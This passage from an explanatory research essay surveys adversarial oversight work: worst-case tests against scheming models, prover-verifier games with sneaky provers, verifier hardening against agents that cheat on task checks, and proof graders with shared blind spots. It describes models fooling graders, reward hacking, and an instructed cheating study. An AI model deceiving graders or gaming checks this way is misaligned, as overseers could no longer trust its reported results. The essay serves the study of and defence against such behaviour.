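Getting this below 5% takes 332 checks. The limit holds even against a policy trained for years to win over the organizer, but it depends on a complete list of requirements, which nobody has for most research plans.

### Whether worst-case tests are fair

Some researchers want to test oversight methods against models built to defeat them. In the version Ansh describes, a red team supplies a model that tries to undermine the method, and a blue team must show that the method still works. The main reason for such tests is scheming, in which an AI deliberately behaves well when it expects bad behavior to be caught and badly when it doesn't. A scheming model could recognize an ordinary test and pass it.

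Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who helped draft the essay, wrote in a comment on it that he expected no method based on weak-to-strong generalization to look good by this standard. He expected some methods that strengthen the overseer to meet it, and considered them a more reliable response to scheming.

This setup deliberately puts methods that rely on generalization at a disadvantage, because a red team can supply a model that matches every available label and behaves badly everywhere else. Generalizing from the labels then doesn't help, but an overseer that has become better at spotting bad answers might still catch them.

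Ansh agrees that these methods would look weak but considers the test "probably overly conservative". Some of the methods read a model's internal representations, so the red team can attack them only if it is allowed to shape those representations. Ansh thinks real scheming models are unlikely to have that ability. The strictest tests also rely on the assumption that researchers will learn little about how training makes models generalize, which is what this line of research is meant to find out. But Ansh doesn't offer a better test and finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that the methods work on scheming models.

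Tests with deliberately bad models can also be too easy. *Protocol evaluations*, an essay on such tests, describes a hypothetical lab that suspects its training method of producing a malicious model. To test a defense, a red team plants a hidden flaw in the model. If the defense is to erase the model's weights and repeat the original training, it would remove the planted flaw and get a perfect score. But if the training method was the problem, retraining would produce the same kind of malicious model again.

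The essay recommends combining ordinary and worst-case results, weighted by the probability of scheming. Suppose a method works 95% of the time with a model that isn't scheming and 40% of the time with one that is. If the probability of scheming is 10%, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 ≈ 0.90. Nobody knows the probability of scheming precisely, so the essay suggests it may be better to consider the three numbers separately.

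The objection about generalization has less force for a grader trained on easy problems, because a red team could control the policy instead of the grader. A red team that controlled the grader could supply one that is right on every easy problem and wrong on every hard one, but that test would reveal nothing about what ordinary training produces. In the Codenames experiment, the overseer stayed fixed and only the policy was rewarded for misleading. Researchers could likewise train a grader normally on easy problems, keep it fixed, and measure how far a policy could exploit whatever rule the grader had learned.

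The result would still be pessimistic for ordinary training, where policies earn no bonus for being wrong. The same training without the bonus, which the Codenames researchers also ran, gives a more realistic figure. Both runs require known correct answers, so developers would have to do them in a subject where answers can be checked, as Ansh proposes for tests of oversight in general.

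## Training the verifier on solutions written to fool it

The overseers in the Codenames experiment kept the same flaws throughout training. Developers can instead collect the answers that fool a grader, label them correctly and retrain the grader on them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this for several rounds with grade-school mathematics problems. Most of their graders became harder to exploit, but the policies solved fewer problems than a policy trained only to be correct. The team did not test the graders on problems harder than those used in training.

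### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner's team calls the policy a prover and the grader a verifier. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same model family could write.

Soundness is close to requiring an adversarial false acceptance rate of zero, but it covers only attackers of the same kind as the helpful prover. This is enough for a developer who needs to trust one model, but a stronger model would need a new test. No neural network is likely to have either property perfectly, so the team looked for a prover that is usually correct and convincing, and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks.

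*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the idea of training the two models against each other and proved that the order of play matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the game can settle on useless solutions, whereas a verifier that commits first has to withstand the best attack the prover can then find. In the paper's experiments, verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

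Kirchner and colleagues proved that when the verifier moves first, their version of the game has a stable outcome if and only if completeness and soundness are achievable. The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find this outcome.

### Rewards for helping and for fooling

One language model plays both kinds of prover, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it should write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The main reward compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role:

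reward = score − average, if the score is above average and the solution fits the role

reward = −(score − average), if the score is above average and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1, if the score is average or lower

The table applies this rule to four made-up solutions with an average score of 1.0.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
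|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct | 0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a convincing wrong solution loses 0.4 and an unconvincing correct one loses 1. The team put convincingness ahead of correctness because training went better that way. They also tried a stricter rule, which gave any solution that fitted the role the verifier's score, while any other received −2. Under that rule, sneaky solutions quickly became wrong but were slow to become convincing.

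The team suspected that the stricter rule let the two roles develop different writing styles. A verifier could then get its labels right by recognizing the sneaky role's style, without checking any mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. It could do so easily throughout training under the stricter rule. Under the main rule, its accuracy fell from almost perfect at the end of the first round to hardly better than guessing in the last. Deliberately wrong solutions can therefore give a grader a new surface sign to learn, unless the correct solutions look the same.

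### One round of training

The team enlarged the grade-school problem set from Cobbe's team with 100,000 synthetic problems and split it in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. A round has four steps:

1. The team samples solutions to the verifier's problems from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, balancing correct and wrong solutions from each.
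2. They train a verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
3. They train a prover on the other problems with reinforcement learning, assigning it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the mixture for the next verifier.

Both models start each round from their original weights, so later verifiers differ from earlier ones only in their training data. The first verifier trains only on the original prover's solutions, in which most mistakes are honest. The next one also trains on wrong solutions that fooled the first, with the correct labels.

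OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions to one problem changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. By round 3, it multiplied correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. A verifier that checked only the arithmetic would accept the round 3 solution.

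GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the sneaky solutions fit this pattern. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The solutions increasingly had a single flaw among otherwise sound steps.

### How hard the verifiers were to exploit

To test each verifier, the team trained new provers purely to attack it. Some attackers used the main sneaky reward, some used the stricter one, and others received only the verifier's score, with no reward for being wrong, as in ordinary training on a grader. Attackers generally needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The results depended strongly on the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used to pretrain it.

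| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three kinds of attacker could still exploit it until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attacker succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

The result for equal sizes is surprising, since a stronger verifier should be better at checking solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. Equal-sized verifiers did become somewhat more robust in a variant where the prover had no assigned role and trained only on the verifier's score.

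The finding that no attacker succeeded is also a weaker claim than soundness. A sneaky attack counted as successful only if at least 95% of its solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct solutions. Suppose correct solutions average 2.0, half of the wrong ones score 3.0 and the other half score −1.0. The wrong solutions average 1.0, so the attack counts as a failure, even though half of them outscore the average correct solution. For the attacker that received only the verifier's score, success meant driving accuracy below 20%, so a fall to 25% would not have counted.

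The variant without roles is the most relevant to the argument about persuasive answers. In each round, the team trained the prover on the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy collapsed, then added correct and wrong solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover generally trained for longer before its accuracy collapsed. Developers could therefore use a policy's over-optimized answers to repair a grader, provided they can label them as correct or wrong.

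Similar evidence exists for graders of chat responses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the starting policy and won more comparisons judged by a language model. However, the judge may share some of the reward models' preferences.

### What people could check

Training only for correct answers produced accurate but strange solutions, which became longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. To measure the effect, Kirchner's team asked 75 people to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each, without paper or a calculator. They collected almost 16,000 judgements, leaving out four people who did no better than chance. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions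 as on less optimized ones.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original prover's, and more of them were correct. The prover's training used no human judgements, so learning to write for a small verifier had also made its solutions clearer to people.

The main study did not include sneaky solutions, so the only human evidence on them comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had one minute per solution. Their accuracy fell as the sneaky prover advanced through the rounds. But they judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain the fall instead. Practice is a less likely explanation because it should have improved their accuracy.

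If the pilot result holds, the same training that makes a verifier harder to fool also produces a prover that is better at fooling people. The team suggests using the prover's solutions to train models that point out errors. A developer who did this would still have to keep the deployed model from taking the sneaky role, since the same weights are used for both roles.

### The accuracy cost of clear solutions

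The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their final accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner's team calls the lost accuracy a legibility tax, and thought it might be smaller if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for the verifier.

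Kim and Lee tested that arrangement. They first trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

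This changes the meaning of completeness. The verifier must accept a translated solution that is correct, but the solver doesn't have to solve every problem correctly. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator lost reward for making the wrong answer more convincing than average.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
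| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation reduced accuracy by about one problem out of 1,024. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable because the prover in that game fell much further behind than OpenAI's had. Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They ran only two rounds and didn't ask people to judge the translations. Sneaky translators needed more steps to fool the second verifier, which is some evidence that it had become more robust.

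### From easy problems to hard ones

None of this shows that a verifier trained on sneaky solutions to easy problems would catch sneaky solutions to hard ones. Kirchner's team had the correct answer to every problem, and used these answers to label the verifier's training data, reward the prover and measure the results. They expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to get. They hope that training on varied subjects where answers can be checked would carry over to other subjects, but they used only one dataset.

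All of its problems were also at grade-school level. A verifier can catch 5 × 9 = 36 by multiplying again, and can catch the wrong age for Shawna by rereading the question. A sneaky solution to a hard problem could contain a mistake in a step that the verifier can't redo. Completeness may also fail on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without access to reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

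No published experiment appears to have trained a grader on adversarial solutions to easy problems and then tested it on adversarial solutions to hard ones. Zhang and colleagues used hard science questions and a deceptive model in their test, but they had not trained the verifier on deceptive arguments. Other teams have done this training, but their tests on harder problems used solutions with ordinary mistakes.

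*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) comes closest. The researchers trained a generator to turn correct steps in MATH solutions into wrong ones, while a process reward model learned to detect the changes. The generator earned 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepted, 0 for one it caught and −1 if the step was still correct. A program decided whether a step was correct by comparing it with a reference solution, so some labels may have been wrong.

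The team then used the grader to guide four other models through new problems, and compared it with one trained using ReST-MCTS, an existing method. Judging from the published scores, the adversarially trained grader was on average about 1 percentage point worse on MATH500 but 5 points better on OlympiadBench, which has olympiad-level problems. This is encouraging because the benefit appeared on problems harder than the training set, but the models the grader guided had not been trained to fool it.

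Juneja's team also trained a policy, Gemma 3 12B, on the grader's scores. The policy's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 35.6% to 48.0%, compared with 43.2% for a policy trained with the ReST-MCTS grader. The training problems came from MATH, which the grader had also trained on. The team reports the policy's accuracy but not how many of its wrong answers the grader accepted.

Transfer could fail on mistakes like the ones this grader missed. It accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series that didn't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where its conditions didn't hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator had trouble producing such mistakes, so the grader had little training on them. These mistakes probably matter more in advanced mathematics, where solutions cite more theorems.

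In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic against a sneaky generator in a similar way. To confirm that a changed step was harmful, they had another model finish the solution several times from both the original step and the changed one. They kept the changed step only if that model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the changed version. After two rounds, the critic's score for judging steps rose from 78.0% to 84.2% on grade-school problems and from 67.8% to 76.5% on OlympiadBench.

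The errors in those tests were ordinary. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions from reasoning models, the critic's average score also rose, from 54.9% to 60.5%, but this was because it accepted more correct steps. Adversarial training was meant to make the critic better at catching wrong steps, but its false acceptance rate rose from 36.0% to 47.2%.

Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, also trained a model to find deliberately hidden errors. They mixed easy and hard problems in training and gave the model the correct answer when it looked for errors, so their experiments don't test this kind of transfer either.

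Suitable test material is beginning to appear. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides flawed solutions in difficult subjects, with expert notes on each error. Experts extensively revised the flawed solutions in one of its sets, which is based on GPQA Diamond. That set could show whether a grader trained on easy sneaky solutions notices mistakes written by experts, but the grader would still need to be tested against a policy trained to fool it.

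### Repairing verifiers with weaker models

A verifier may also face attackers stronger than those used to train it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in programs that check whether AI agents have completed computer tasks. Gaps in these programs can let an agent earn full marks without doing the work. The researchers used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to find and repair the gaps, then tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models.

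They first isolated each verifier so that an agent couldn't alter it. Luna, which could read the verifier's code, then searched for ways to cheat, and a second copy of Luna proposed a repair. The team accepted a repair only if it passed a review, known honest solutions still passed, and a fresh attempt at the task also passed. They then repeated the search on the repaired version, up to 15 times.

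The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. In the first two rows, the researchers told it to cheat.

| Share of attempts | Original verifier | Isolated only | Isolated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating succeeded without sight of the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating succeeded with the verifier's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
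| Honest attempts passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The weaker model's repairs clearly made cheating harder for a stronger one, and honest work was almost as likely to pass as before. Repeating the search also helped. When the team instead collected attacks in advance and repaired only once, cheating with the code visible still succeeded at least 72.5% of the time.

The checks on each repair were necessary because a verifier can become harder to cheat simply by rejecting more work, including honest work, which improves soundness but reduces completeness. Without the checks, the success rate of cheating with the code visible fell further, to 57.5%, but honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time.

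The repaired verifiers were still far from sound. On 53 tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, Opus 5 cheated successfully in 81.1% of attempts when it could see the verifier's code and in none when it couldn't. A policy in training normally can't read the code, but it could still learn to cheat from its rewards, so the 0% rate may understate how often it would succeed.

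Zeng and colleagues have not yet used the repaired verifiers in reinforcement learning. They tested the same tasks they had repaired, and the verifiers were programs rather than learned graders. Their results show that repairs can withstand some attackers stronger than the model that made the repairs, but not that training a grader on easy problems protects it on hard ones.

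## Grading proofs after the human labels run out

The adversarial training in the previous section used answer keys to label the solutions that had fooled a grader. A written proof has no answer key, and a hard one takes an expert to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a proof grader ahead of the policy training on its scores. Experts scored the first proofs, but models supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. The policy reached gold-medal level in two high-school olympiads, but the paper doesn't report how often the grader accepts wrong proofs from the trained policy.

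### From expert scores to a verifier

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof. A language model wrote candidate proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Experts then scored a random sample, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to proofs with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to fatally flawed ones.

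The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists the flaws it finds and then gives a score. If its output has the required format, it earns:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

In the worked example, a policy hid its doubtful steps in citations. One scoring rule addresses this by withholding full marks from any proof that relies on a result from a paper without also proving that result.

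### Checking that the reported flaws are real

With this reward, a verifier can give a bad proof the right score and earn full marks even if the flaws it lists don't exist. The experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became:

reward = (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of the analysis

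On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's ratings, so part of the gain may only reflect learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, give stronger evidence for the idea, because experts had marked the errors in their proofs. On a test set of only 94 proofs, their verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid university-level proofs when they rewarded only its verdicts and 72.1% when they also rewarded its reasons. On their full benchmark of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'.

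### A generator that assesses its own proofs

The team then trained a policy, which they call the generator, on the verifier's scores. They had noticed that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

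The proof score comes from the verifier. The assessment score is high if the generator's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates the reasons highly. The table shows the reward in five made-up cases, assuming the meta-verifier gives the reasons full marks.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
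| Wrong, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, and the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, and the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a flaw gives the generator a higher reward than denying it if the verifier finds the flaw, but lowers the reward by 0.24 if the verifier misses it. Training therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. The generator's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but training can enforce this only for flaws that the verifier finds.

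### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws a single analysis may miss. These proofs are useful for training the next verifier, but only with reliable labels. The team produced the labels as follows:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof n times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m separate judgements. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the flaw.
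3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that the meta-verifier confirms, the proof gets 1.
5. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

The procedure relies on the observations that more analyses are more likely to include one that finds a real flaw, and that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The next verifier trains on the automatic labels and may learn to find flaws in one analysis that previously took many. Shao and colleagues write that these labels aligned well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure.

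Whether a flaw gets the right label depends on how often a single analysis finds it. The table shows this relationship for 32 analyses and k = 3, values chosen for illustration. The calculation assumes that the analyses are independent and that all confirmed reports give the same score.

| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw and the meta-verifier confirms it | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled correct |
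|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 21.4% | 59.2% | 19.4% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 27.1% | 72.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repeated verification works very well when each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a proof's flaw. When the chance is 5%, most of the flawed proofs drop out of the automatically labeled data, so the next verifier gets few examples of the flaws it most needs training on. More analyses would help in both cases, but not when the verifier has no chance of finding the flaw. The flawed proof is then labeled 1, and the next verifier learns to treat such proofs as correct. The meta-verifier can't prevent this, because it reviews only the flaws that some analysis has reported.

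Persuasive errors therefore survive only when no copy of the verifier flags them, or when the meta-verifier rejects the flags. These errors may be rare at first, but the generator receives full reward for them in every round.

### What the experts checked

The team used far more computation for the contests. They started with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then had the generator revise the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses or 16 rounds were complete. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

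| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Experts also graded the generator's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems.

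The verifier graded the other tests. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, it scored the generator's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison favors the generator, because only the generator had trained on scores from a verifier in the same project.

The expert results are good evidence that the generator learned to write correct proofs, but weaker evidence about how often the verifier accepts wrong ones. The fully solved problems all passed the 64 analyses, and for the others the generator typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. However, only four of the 24 contest problems were not fully solved, which is too few wrong proofs to estimate a false acceptance rate. To estimate it, experts would have to grade a large sample of proofs from the trained generator, including many that the verifier had accepted.

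### Flaws that every copy misses

In later work, Kong and colleagues had their verifier check each proof eight times and accepted a proof only if it passed every time. Compared with a single check, this reduced the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, and the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks had missed flaws independently at the same 23% rate, all eight would have accepted fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000. Instead, about two thirds of the invalid proofs that a typical single check accepted were accepted by all eight.

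Stronger models have similar trouble. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had GPT-5 grade 48 wrong proofs that a weaker model had written for hard olympiad problems. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, and neither taking a majority vote over five judgements nor including a correct solution in the prompt fixed this.

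Grading with different models helps if they miss different flaws. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured this in a system that largely follows DeepSeek's reward design but omits the reward for self-assessment. The system used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on written proofs and judgements, and one trained with reinforcement learning to write proofs. They audited 300 proofs from the system's search, chosen to include many difficult ones with high scores. Each version judged every proof eight times.

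| Judgements that had to give full marks | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement-trained and fine-tuned, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Reinforcement-trained and fine-tuned, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three, 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

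This is the closest published measurement to the one missing from DeepSeek's paper, and 1.1% is low for proofs from such a heavy search. But the panel also rejects four correct proofs in five. That is acceptable in a contest, where the search can continue, but a grader this strict would rarely reward a correct proof in training.

The versions also shared mistakes. The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the general release accepted six of those eight, although it accepted fewer than a third of wrong proofs overall. Two wrong proofs got full marks in all 24 judgements. One had only a minor slip, but the other used an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. DeepSeek's labelling procedure would give such a proof a 1.

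The true rate may be higher than 1.1%, because the reference grades came from a jury of three other models. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, while its own verifiers and the jury had both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a "shared blind spot in model-based verification". Outside mathematics, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine model judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

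A different way of checking can find flaws that repetition misses. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three ordinary pipelines repeatedly accepted invalid research-level proofs. A verifier that strictly checked every step caught all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. With so few invalid proofs tested, though, the verifier could still accept around 25% of invalid proofs in general.

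The errors that graders miss are often gaps in the argument. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in the benchmark by Kong's team, 66% had reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps, and 22% had structural errors such as incomplete arguments. A policy could learn to write proofs like these without detecting the gaps.

### Keeping some human labels

A verifier can learn the wrong rule even from expert labels. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a trivial program could guess the labels in one collection of proofs with 65% accuracy, better than GPT-4.1. It marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise right if the proof contained a row of three dashes. The models in the collection were bad at geometry, and those that wrote the most correct proofs often separated sections with dashes.

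The team then trained a verifier on this collection. On a separate set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. But on problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions that reached it rose only from 60% to 63%. The team suspects that the verifier had mainly learned to detect missing justifications and other matters of style. If the argument is right, a grader that tracks plausibility would behave this way, although the verifier may also have become better calibrated.

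People can also check samples of automatic labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, kept a label only if five judgements from three models agreed, then sorted the proofs into batches by problem source, prompt and the model that wrote them. People checked a sample of each batch, and 12 of the 30 batches failed, even though the models had agreed on every label. In the other 18, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average.

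The checks took under 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 hours to label everything by hand. If people could recognize the flaws, running such checks in every round could reveal a blind spot before the next verifier learned it. Yang's team didn't train a policy against their verifier, so they had no later rounds to check.

### What a formal checker does and doesn't settle

Persuasion doesn't work on Lean's kernel. As *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it, "a proof checker cannot be flattered". Formal systems can also compete on contest problems with systems that write proofs in natural language. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, as many as their own system did.

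The formal statement can still differ from the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that a − b is never negative when a and b are whole numbers. This is false, since 3 − 5 is −2. But if the formal statement declares a, b and their difference to be natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and the statement becomes provable. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the ordinary wording would believe the false claim.

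Lean can also supply labels for written proofs. For *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean, without showing it whether the Lean code worked. If a Lean step failed, they labelled the matching written step and all later steps as incorrect. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human annotation.

Most of the wrong labels marked sound proofs as incorrect. In an early audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those 20 had sound mathematics and faulty Lean code. The team removed the types of failure usually caused by the code, though some sound steps are still labelled incorrect. These errors are less likely than the opposite kind to lead to false acceptance, because a verifier trained on them would tend to be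 too strict.

The Lean labels don't depend on a verifier detecting the flaw, so they can expose mistakes that models share. The verdicts of four leading commercial models all differed from the labels on the same 26 of 200 test proofs, although some of those labels may be wrong. A small verifier trained on the Lean labels reached 66.4% balanced accuracy on human-graded olympiad proofs, compared with 57.0% for one trained on the step labels of Lightman and colleagues. But when choosing among 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 32.4% for a random choice.

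A model must still check that the written steps match the formal ones. A policy trained on this combined check could learn to pair a valid formal proof with a written argument that skips the difficult step. The finished verifier reads only ordinary language, so a policy could also learn to exploit it, as it could any other learned grader. Lafuente-Mercado's team suggests using the verifier as a reward model but hasn't yet trained a policy on its scores.
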